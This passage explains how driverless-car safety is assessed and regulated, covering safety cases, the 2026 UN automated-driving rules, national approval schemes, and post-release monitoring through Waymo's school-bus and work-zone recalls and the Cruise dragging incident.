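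Showing that a system is not ready requires much less trust in the tests than showing that it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Even if the tests exaggerated the crash rate a hundredfold, Autoware would still crash about ten times as often as the average human driver, so no public road driving is needed to show that it isn't ready.

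## Building the safety case and obtaining approval

Simulation, track tests and road tests are not enough on their own, so developers have to combine the results, usually in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and the nuclear and railway industries also use them.

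The developer starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the sub-claims to the top claim. Assumptions are what the developer relies on without proof. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false even though the evidence for it looks good. A careful developer lists the defeaters and answers them.

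### A safety case for pedestrian crossings

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on mapped city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain. One branch of its safety case covers marked pedestrian crossings. The top claim is that the car hits a pedestrian in at most two of every million encounters, where an encounter is an approach to a crossing that somebody is using or about to use. The car's main detector uses cameras and lidar, and a separate emergency brake uses radar.

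| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The main detector misses a pedestrian until too late in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 recorded encounters with different people, none missed | The recordings represent the people who use these crossings |
| 2. If the main detector misses someone, the radar brake fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 runs with the main detector switched off, no collisions | The two systems fail for unrelated reasons |
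| 3. The car detects the pedestrian but still hits them in at most 1 encounter in a million | Simulation, checked against 40 track tests | Simulated brakes and pedestrians behave like real ones |
| 4. The car stops carrying passengers when the rain gets too heavy | 200 recorded changes in the weather | The car measures rain correctly |

The first two limits come from the 3/n rule for a record with no failures. Multiplying them gives a limit of one collision per million encounters, and the third sub-claim adds one more per million, for a total of two per million. The fourth sub-claim is that the car operates only in the conditions that the rest of the evidence covers.

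### Where an assessor should attack it

An assessor should begin with the limit in the top claim. If the taxi has an encounter every 2 kilometres, two collisions per million encounters means one collision every million kilometres. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates implies one crash that injures a pedestrian every 4.7 million kilometres, including crashes away from crossings. All four sub-claims could therefore be true while the taxi hit people almost five times as often as human drivers injure them. To match the human drivers, the company would have to lower the limit to about 0.4 collisions per million encounters.

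The assessor should also ask how the company found its 3,000 recorded encounters. If engineers searched the logs for pedestrians the detector had reported, the sample excludes everyone it missed, and the clean record does not show how reliably it detects pedestrians. The company needs a separate way to find missed pedestrians, such as having staff watch video that was not selected using the detector.

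Another simple check is to count the kinds of people who appear in the sample. If one person in 500 at these crossings uses a wheelchair, 3,000 encounters should include about six wheelchair users. A random sample would include none about once in 400 times, so if this one has none, the company probably recorded in the wrong places or at the wrong times. This matters because a detector that missed every wheelchair user would have a miss rate of at least 2 in 1,000, twice the limit.

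The weakest step is multiplying the two failure rates, because it assumes the failures are independent. A child who steps out from behind a parked van may be hidden from the cameras, the lidar and the radar. If shared causes make the radar brake fail in a tenth of the encounters the main detector misses, the collision rate from missed pedestrians rises from 1 to 100 per million. The 3,000 radar runs can't rule this out, because they used ordinary pedestrians rather than those the main detector tends to miss.

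The company could collect real or simulated cases the main detector missed and test the radar brake on those. With 300 cases and no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on the brake's failure rate in such cases. The company could then claim at most 10 collisions per million from missed pedestrians, which is ten times its original figure but much better supported.

The table does not show two problems. The claim covers only marked crossings, so the assessor has to check that another branch covers pedestrians who cross elsewhere, as the pedestrian in Tempe did. The evidence may also come from different software releases. If the detector results come from the March release and the simulations from the June release, the company has not shown that any single version meets both sub-claims.

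### UL 4600, Waymo and Aurora

UL 4600, a standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a vehicle without human supervision has to cover. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a design or particular tests. Much of it consists of prompts that list hazards, assumptions and common mistakes for the developer to consider. Some prompts are mandatory, but developers may depart from others if they state a reason. The standard also requires an independent assessment.

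The prompts in UL 4600 make it harder for a team to forget details such as wheelchair users or a fault that disables two sensors together. But two developers can follow the standard and still accept very different levels of risk, because each chooses its own limits.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach to safety cases. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021, after buying Uber's self-driving division. That division had published its own safety case framework after the Tempe crash.

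| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system is free of unreasonable risk | The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads |
| First division | By source of hazard: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service | Five claims: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy |
| What outsiders can see | Methods, some release criteria and detailed crash results | A broad tree of claims, with little of the evidence |

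Aurora's tree covers foreseeable misuse and the company's conduct as well as driving, and it makes a missing subject easier to spot. Waymo's publications give outsiders more evidence for judging whether its claims are true, because they include test criteria, such as the comparison with an attentive reference driver, and results from millions of miles of driving. Neither company has published its full case, so outsiders can examine the reasoning but can't check most of the evidence behind a release.

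In spring 2025, Aurora completed its safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston and began running them. Within weeks, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked for a person in the driver's seat because its vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its safety case showed nobody was needed there. Outsiders could not tell which company was right without seeing the evidence.

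### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts with closely matching technical requirements. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that leaves approval to each country. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to UNECE.

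Under both texts, an automated driving system (ADS) must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must also show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The main steps are:

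| Step | What the manufacturer does | What the assessor does | Paragraphs in the global regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Sets up processes to find and control risks throughout the system's life | Audits the processes | 5.1 and 6.1 |
| Test evidence | Combines simulation, track and road tests, and shows that each is credible | Judges whether the test environments are suitable | 5.2 and 6.2 |
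| Safety case | Describes the system and its limits, sets out claims, arguments and evidence, and has the case independently reviewed | Assesses the case | 5.3 and 6.3 |
| Confirmatory tests | Supports the tests | May run its own | 6.3.3 |

In Regulation 185, the first number of each corresponding paragraph is two higher, so 6.3.3 becomes 8.3.3. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report serious events. Vehicles must also store safety-related data.

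The safety management audit covers the company as well as the car. An assessor might check who can stop a release, how test drivers report problems and whether anyone acts on the reports. Before the Tempe crash, a good audit could have found that Uber's test operators were meeting situations on the road that its software did not allow for, but it would not have shown whether the car could stop in time.

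The human-driver standard is open to interpretation. Guidance proposed to the UN group, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, taking account of national differences, and could use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or both. The proposal does not treat any one approach as better than the others.

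The manufacturer's choice of reference driver can affect the verdict. As the motorway cut-in showed, the same crash can count as unpreventable or as a failure, depending on how quickly the reference driver reacts. An assessor should therefore examine that choice before looking at the results.

Some requirements on driving behaviour are stricter. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must also comply with traffic rules and try to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. The January draft required a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco would have broken this rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers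 in the US, objects that help may not arrive quickly everywhere.

A manufacturer may still obtain approval after a crash during testing. Under an SAE proposal recorded by UNECE, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any crash involving the system in its road tests or in confirmatory tests. If the system helped cause the crash, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, how it had fixed the problem.

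Confirmatory tests let the assessor check the safety case directly. According to UNECE, a European Commission proposal lets assessors choose scenarios based on the system description and the claims in the safety case, including some scenarios outside the operational design domain (ODD). For the taxi, an assessor might have a wheelchair user cross the road in light rain, then increase the rain to see whether the car stops carrying passengers. But the tests are optional for each country, and a few runs can reveal a serious error but cannot prove a rate of two in a million.

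### Adopted, but not yet in force

The Global Technical Regulation entered the UN's registry on 24 June, but it has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 treaty is expected to begin its own process for incorporating all or part of the text into national rules. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why to the UN forum in writing.

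Regulation 185 is still legally a draft. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around the end of January 2027. Countries that object, or give notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date, will not be bound by it then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a shorter expected wait of roughly one month.

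Experts are still working out how to apply the rules. A series of workshops on this began in October, and in November the working party on automated vehicles sent the forum a guidance document for both texts, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among that month's session papers. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UK has found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching instructions for assessors, and vice versa. Japan has proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need their own provisions, because investigators may struggle to trace the cause of a crash through a single network.

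If a requirement has no instruction for assessing it, one authority may demand a track test while another accepts a paragraph of text. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, sensibly calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

### Type approval and self-certification

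The UN drew up two texts partly because countries disagree about who should decide that a car meets the rules. The EU uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The US uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards.

A safety case fits type approval fairly easily, because an assessor already examines documents and test results before sale. Under mutual recognition, however, other countries depend on that assessor's skill. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence rules applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, the UK explained that they applied only to the authority that grants it. A weak assessment in one country could therefore put cars on the roads of many others.

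Self-certification is quicker and leaves the manufacturer clearly responsible, but it needs rules that a manufacturer can apply without asking for anyone else's judgement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that "competent and careful" is not such a rule. US law requires safety standards to be objective, and two engineers could reasonably disagree about what a careful driver would do. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could require safety cases through a separate documentation regulation and audit them, without approving them before sale.

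Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, agrees that the human-driver standard needs objective criteria. But it warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants NHTSA to consider evaluating their claims itself or requiring independent experts to do so. It also says that a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from existing safety standards.

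### China, the EU and the UK

China has turned similar principles into a binding national standard. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver performing the same task. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, show clearly whether automation is ready, active or off, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a takeover request.

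At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the country's rules were based on the draft global regulation but had additional and more detailed provisions. This illustrates how the 1998 treaty works. A manufacturer may be able to reuse much of one safety case in China and Europe, but it still has to meet China's extra requirements and get separate Chinese approval.

The EU has allowed type approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses since 2022. The vehicle must meet performance requirements and pass tests, and the manufacturer must have a safety management system and documents showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The main limit is that, under the small-series scheme, manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type in the EU each year.

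In March 2026 the EU began to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a maximum speed of 30 km/h and lists test scenarios for the approval authority to adapt to each car park. In one scenario, testers put an object on the car's route in up to eight places, including behind a bend and just past the top of a ramp. The car must stop for the object and continue when they remove it.

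The valet-parking rules also show how a fixed test can favour the manufacturer. The test object is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. If the system can't detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify a standing child, and the car could pass in all eight places. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra tests, so it should question this choice before testing begins.

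The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the UN rules are likely to inform the technical approval of vehicles, while the Act adds authorisation, operator licensing and supervision of vehicles in use. As of July, the government still had to write much of the secondary legislation.

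### The US plan for competency tests

The US voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but Sidley considered it almost certain that the country would not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is planning an approach closer to a driving test. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency intends to seek comment on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said in July that manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements.

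NHTSA has not yet settled which skills to test, but recent problems suggest some candidates. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. In a competency test, testers could place a bus with flashing red lights on a track, vary the speed, lighting and approach, and require the car to stop every time. Autoware's results at the University of Michigan showed that this kind of test can expose a system that is far from ready.

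Passing the test would show much less than failing it. If a car stops for a stopped school bus in all 30 runs, the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 10 per cent on its failure rate. A taxi that met one stopped school bus a day could still drive past one every ten days on average. Raising the number of runs to 3,000 would lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, but only for buses and roads like those in the test.

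Officials want to complete the requirements before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029. On 31 July, NHTSA asked for comment on an update to its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on competencies, safety cases and safety management. Comments close on 31 July 2027, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summary. The guidance would not bind manufacturers and is separate from the planned rule on competencies.

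Congress could also change the law. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

### Fixed tests or a safety case

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make a legal requirement for safety more concrete. Regulators can specify metrics and checklists that show a system is safe enough, or they can define "safety" and "risk" more precisely and give manufacturers more freedom in showing how they have met the definition. The US plan is closer to the metrics and checklists approach, while the UN rules are closer to the definitions approach.

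Fixed tests have the advantage that everyone can see the rule. Two laboratories should reach the same verdict, small and large companies face the same conditions, and an assessor can't pass a bad car just because its documents are well written. But a manufacturer can train its software for the test, either deliberately or by using the test to measure progress. Randomly varying the tests helps, but someone still has to choose what to vary, and people can't design tests for hazards they haven't thought of.

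A safety case can cover a new kind of vehicle or an unusual road before regulators have devised a test for it. The manufacturer must also explain why a good result in simulation should apply to the road. The drawback is that the manufacturer selects the evidence. An honest list of defeaters helps an assessor, but a lawyer suing the company could also use it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits. That might encourage manufacturers to be candid, but it could also make it harder for injured people to prove what the company knew.

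Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed the danger and that the people who prepared and checked it had assumed the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod had flown for decades, and a long record without a serious crash could mislead a robotaxi company in the same way.

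Assessors also have limited time. Suppose a safety case has 200 claims and an assessor checks 20 at random, thoroughly enough to recognise any that are false. If ten claims are false, the assessor has about a two in three chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is one in ten. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a careless safety case but likely to miss a single serious mistake. The assessor needs enough expertise to recognise which claims matter most, and the Alliance says that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity for assessments as deep as those envisaged in the UN text. The Alliance's members would benefit from lighter review, but the shortage of people who understand both driving software and safety arguments is a real problem.

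The better approach is to use both methods, with fixed tests as a minimum and the safety case as a guide to further testing. Regulators can publish tests for skills that every car needs, such as stopping for a school bus. The assessor can then read the safety case, find the assumption that would cause the most harm if false, and choose a test of it without telling the manufacturer in advance. For the taxi at the crossing, the test scenario would be a child stepping out from behind a parked van, where the main detector and the radar brake are most likely to fail together.

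## Monitoring after release and re-testing each change

An assessor approves one version of the software, and the company soon replaces it. Each release can repair one fault and introduce another, and the vehicles keep encountering situations that nobody tested. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval. A company needs a way to use each bad event to improve its tests and to check whether its repair worked.

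### From an event to a tested fix

Suppose that a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The company should go through these steps:

1. Detect the event. Engineers search the fleet's logs for collisions, hard braking and broken traffic rules. They also need reports from police, schools and the public, because software that fails to recognise a bus won't log an encounter with one.
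2. Restrict operation if the event could happen again and hurt someone. The company might keep its cars off certain roads, or off all roads at certain hours, before it knows the cause.
3. Reconstruct what happened from the raw sensor data, the software version and any messages between the car and remote staff.
4. Find the cause, and find out why no earlier test revealed it.
5. Add a family of tests. One reproduces the event, and the others vary it: the bus is ahead, oncoming or on a side street, the lights are partly hidden, the wait lasts ten seconds or two minutes. Some of these tests should fail on the old software.
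6. Fix the fault.
7. Run the whole regression suite, which contains every test the company has kept from earlier work. A car that now refuses to move near a school bus might block an ambulance.
8. Release the fix in stages, starting with a few cars.
9. Measure whether it worked, against a criterion set beforehand.

The fifth step guards against a fix that is too narrow. If the only new test has a yellow bus stopped straight ahead in daylight, the revised software can pass it and still be as likely as before to drive the car past an oncoming bus at dusk.

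### Silent running and staged release

Before a new release controls any cars, the company can run it in what is often called shadow mode. The old software drives while the new software receives the same live sensor data and plans what it would do. Engineers examine the moments when the two disagree. If the old software waits for a school bus and the new software plans to pull out, the engineers have found a possible fault without exposing anyone to it.

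Silent running has the same weakness as replaying a recording, because the new software's choices don't affect what happens next. If the software plans to pull out while the real car waits, the test can't show whether it would then have stopped in time for a child. And if both versions miss the stop arm, comparing them won't flag the error.

Staged release puts the new software in control of only part of the fleet at first. The table is for a hypothetical fleet that encounters 3,000 stopped school buses a week. In this example, a new fault makes the cars pass one in every 1,000 of those buses.

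| Share of fleet with the new release | Bus encounters in a week | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 30 | 3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 300 | 26 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1,500 | 78 per cent |
| All | 3,000 | 95 per cent |

The small early stages of the rollout limit the harm from a common fault, but they will usually miss a rare one. Running the release in the background on every car for a week would test it on 3,000 encounters before it controlled any car.

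Releasing an urgent repair slowly carries its own risk, because every car still waiting for the update keeps the old fault. The company can restrict the use of those cars in the meantime.

### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began passing stopped school buses more often. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a new driverless release, which reaches the fleet broadly in mid-September |
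| 22 September | A Waymo car drives round a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
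| 25 March | A car passes another Austin bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. The investigators thought similar incidents had likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible.

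Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a more general cause. The software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. These features already existed, and Waymo traces the failure to the August release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

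This is a regression, in which a change to one part of a program breaks something that used to work. Engineers could have tested the new predictions and found them better on average. The problem appeared only when another part of the software used those predictions beside a stopped school bus, which is why the seventh step requires running the whole test suite, not just tests of the part that changed.

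Waymo's monitoring worked fairly well at first. It detected an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo decided on the fix 38 days after that first event and finished installing it 18 days later. In its account, Waymo doesn't mention restricting driving near school buses during those eight weeks.

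The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service for about eight hours a day, while the district's buses were running. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service.

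Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, but all five cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo started installing the fix that day and finished on 17 November, and the latest violation the district had recorded by then was on 14 November. The five violations therefore don't prove, as the lawyers claimed, that the updates weren't working. If the cars were running the old software, Waymo's failure was to tell the district that the problem was dealt with and to let unrepaired cars drive at school hours.

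Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that cameras on all 519 of the Austin district's buses record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo would account for around 1 per cent of them. Waymo reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the Austin totals can't be used to compare the two groups' rates without knowing how many buses each group encountered.

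### After the fix

The violation on 1 December is much harder to explain away, because every affected car had the update by then. A district official told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*) that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. Early that month the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. School Transportation News reports two or three more violations after the test, and a total of 24 by mid-January.

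NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of one incident in Austin. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus that was loading students on an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

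The driving software might have passed a test on its own here, since the car stopped and asked the remote agent. But the agent is part of the system, so the acceptance test has to include the agent. Testers can treat a wrong answer as an injected fault, like a frozen camera, and check what the car does next. They can also measure how often agents answer correctly when the picture is poor or during a busy shift.

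In February, the driverless-truck company Aurora told a US senator that its trucks follow remote advice only if they can do so safely, and that they must remain safe if nobody replies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). It also said that it records every session and investigates human errors. These are sensible rules, but a wrong answer is harder to guard against than a missing one, because software asks for help when it can't interpret the scene, which is also when it is least able to detect bad advice. For school buses, a company could let a single "yes" keep the car stopped but require a second person to confirm a "no". This would cause some unnecessary delays, but the drawback would be modest.

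There is still little evidence about causes. Waymo has explained the failure in the August release, and the NTSB has established the sequence of events on 12 January, but not yet the probable cause. Neither explains the violations on 1 December and 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB has added the 25 March violation to its investigation. The two violations might come from a remnant of the original fault, a failure to recognise certain lights, remote staff or something else.

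Waymo's filing refers to "successful validation" of the fix without describing it, so conclusions about the company's testing are inference. The later violations show that the tests did not cover everything that could make a car pass a school bus, but they do not show which tests were missing. Waymo may have had no test in which a car waits a long time for a bus, or it may have had one in which the simulated bus moved off too soon or the simulated traffic never produced the faulty prediction. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA demanded details of every relevant test and simulation, every related software change, and the role of remote staff.

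In November 2026 NHTSA moved to a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour and has "received no citations since March" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

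### How many clean encounters are enough

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The update ended only about two months after the broad deployment of the August release, while the period after the update could cover nearly a year. Most of the incidents could fall in that longer period even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply.

Weekly rates can mislead as well, because schools close for Thanksgiving and Christmas. Austin's total rose from 19 violations on 20 November to 24 in mid-January, an increase of five in eight weeks. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, we would expect 12 in eight school weeks, and the chance of five or fewer would be 2 per cent, which would suggest that the fix helped. If three of those weeks were holidays, we would expect 7.5, and the chance of five or fewer would be 24 per cent. Measuring violations per bus encounter instead of per week would avoid this problem.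 In December 2025, NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, gave senators a rough idea of that number. *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars before Senate*, a CBS News report, quotes him as saying that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters every single week". Suppose that the figure is 3,000 and that the old software passed one bus in every 1,000, or three a week across the country. By the 3/n rule, a clean week after the fix shows only that the rate is probably no higher than before. To show that the fix removed at least 90 per cent of violations, the company has to bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000:

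| Violations since the fix | Encounters needed | School weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 16 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 21 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 35 |

The company should choose a row before it starts counting. If it plans for 30,000 encounters but extends the trial whenever a car commits a violation by passing a bus, it gives itself several chances to succeed, and the 95 per cent confidence no longer holds. The zero-violation test is also hard to pass. A fix that cut the rate to exactly one in 10,000 would pass with no violations in 30,000 encounters only 5 per cent of the time. A fix that cut it to one in 100,000 would pass 74 per cent of the time.

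These figures assume that somebody notices every violation. If cameras and logs catch only half, the company needs twice as many encounters. Austin has a camera on every bus, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* describes the videos behind the district's count. A district without cameras may never learn of a violation, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

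The total can also hide a higher failure rate in one kind of encounter. If only one encounter in 50 involves a wait of more than a minute, 30,000 encounters include 600 long waits. Even with no failures in those 600, the failure rate for long waits could still be as high as one in 200. The company should count long waits, oncoming buses and calls to remote staff separately.

The December session with real buses couldn't replace this count, because even if each of the two cars had made a pass every five minutes, they would have made only 96 passes in four hours. Such a session is better for collecting data on different buses and lights, which is how Peña described Waymo's work with the district.

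### Restricting where the cars drive

When a company can't fix a fault quickly, it can take the dangerous situation out of the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo did this in April 2026, after an empty car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes the same day to restrict its cars at times and places where flooding was likely. When Waymo filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles in May, this restriction was the only remedy, and engineers were still working on a final one.

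Waymo's first measures to keep its cars out of closed freeway work zones did not prevent further incidents. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (Waymo, 2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering these zones. Six happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

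The seven entries in one day show that cars with the same software can all make the same mistake when they meet the same layout of cones, whereas human drivers make different ones. The first set of measures may have worked better for planned closures with signs than for cones in the next lane. A set of tests based on the Phoenix events would have varied the kind of closure as well as its location.

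Waymo traced the May entries to software that failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second fault resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a reasonable aim, such as keeping out of a bus's way, overrode a more important rule. Fixing it is also risky, because giving work zones higher priority could stop the car from swerving for a stopped vehicle or a fallen ladder. Engineers have to check for this with tests from older parts of the regression suite.

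The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software recognises work zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down reduces the harm if the software again fails to recognise a work zone.

A freeway restriction works immediately, doesn't depend on knowing the cause, and is easy to verify by checking the company's logs for any car on a freeway. But it moves trips onto city streets, where a taxi meets fewer traffic cones and more pedestrians, so the company needs evidence for those streets too. It also needs a written condition for lifting the restriction. "Until the root causes are addressed" is a better condition than "until new measures are in place", and a specified number of clean test runs would be better still.

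### Cruise and the moments after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with the person underneath. Many collision tests could not have revealed this behavior. In Euro NCAP's braking tests, for example, the run can end as soon as the car touches the dummy, so a car that stops after impact gets the same result as one that drives on.

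A test for this behaviour has to continue after the impact. Testers would place a dummy in front of the car, beside it and partly under it, vary which side takes the impact, and hide the dummy from some of the sensors. The car should stay where it is unless staying is clearly more dangerous, as it would be on a railway crossing. It should also stay if the software can't tell what it hit. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped in such cases.

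Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what happened after the first stop. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later. For the three weeks before that, cars with the same fault carried passengers while some of the officials who could have stopped them did not know about the dragging. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

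Investigators can prevent some of this by specifying exactly what they need. In its request to Waymo about the school buses, NHTSA asked that video of any reportable crash start 30 seconds before contact and continue until the car came to a final stop.
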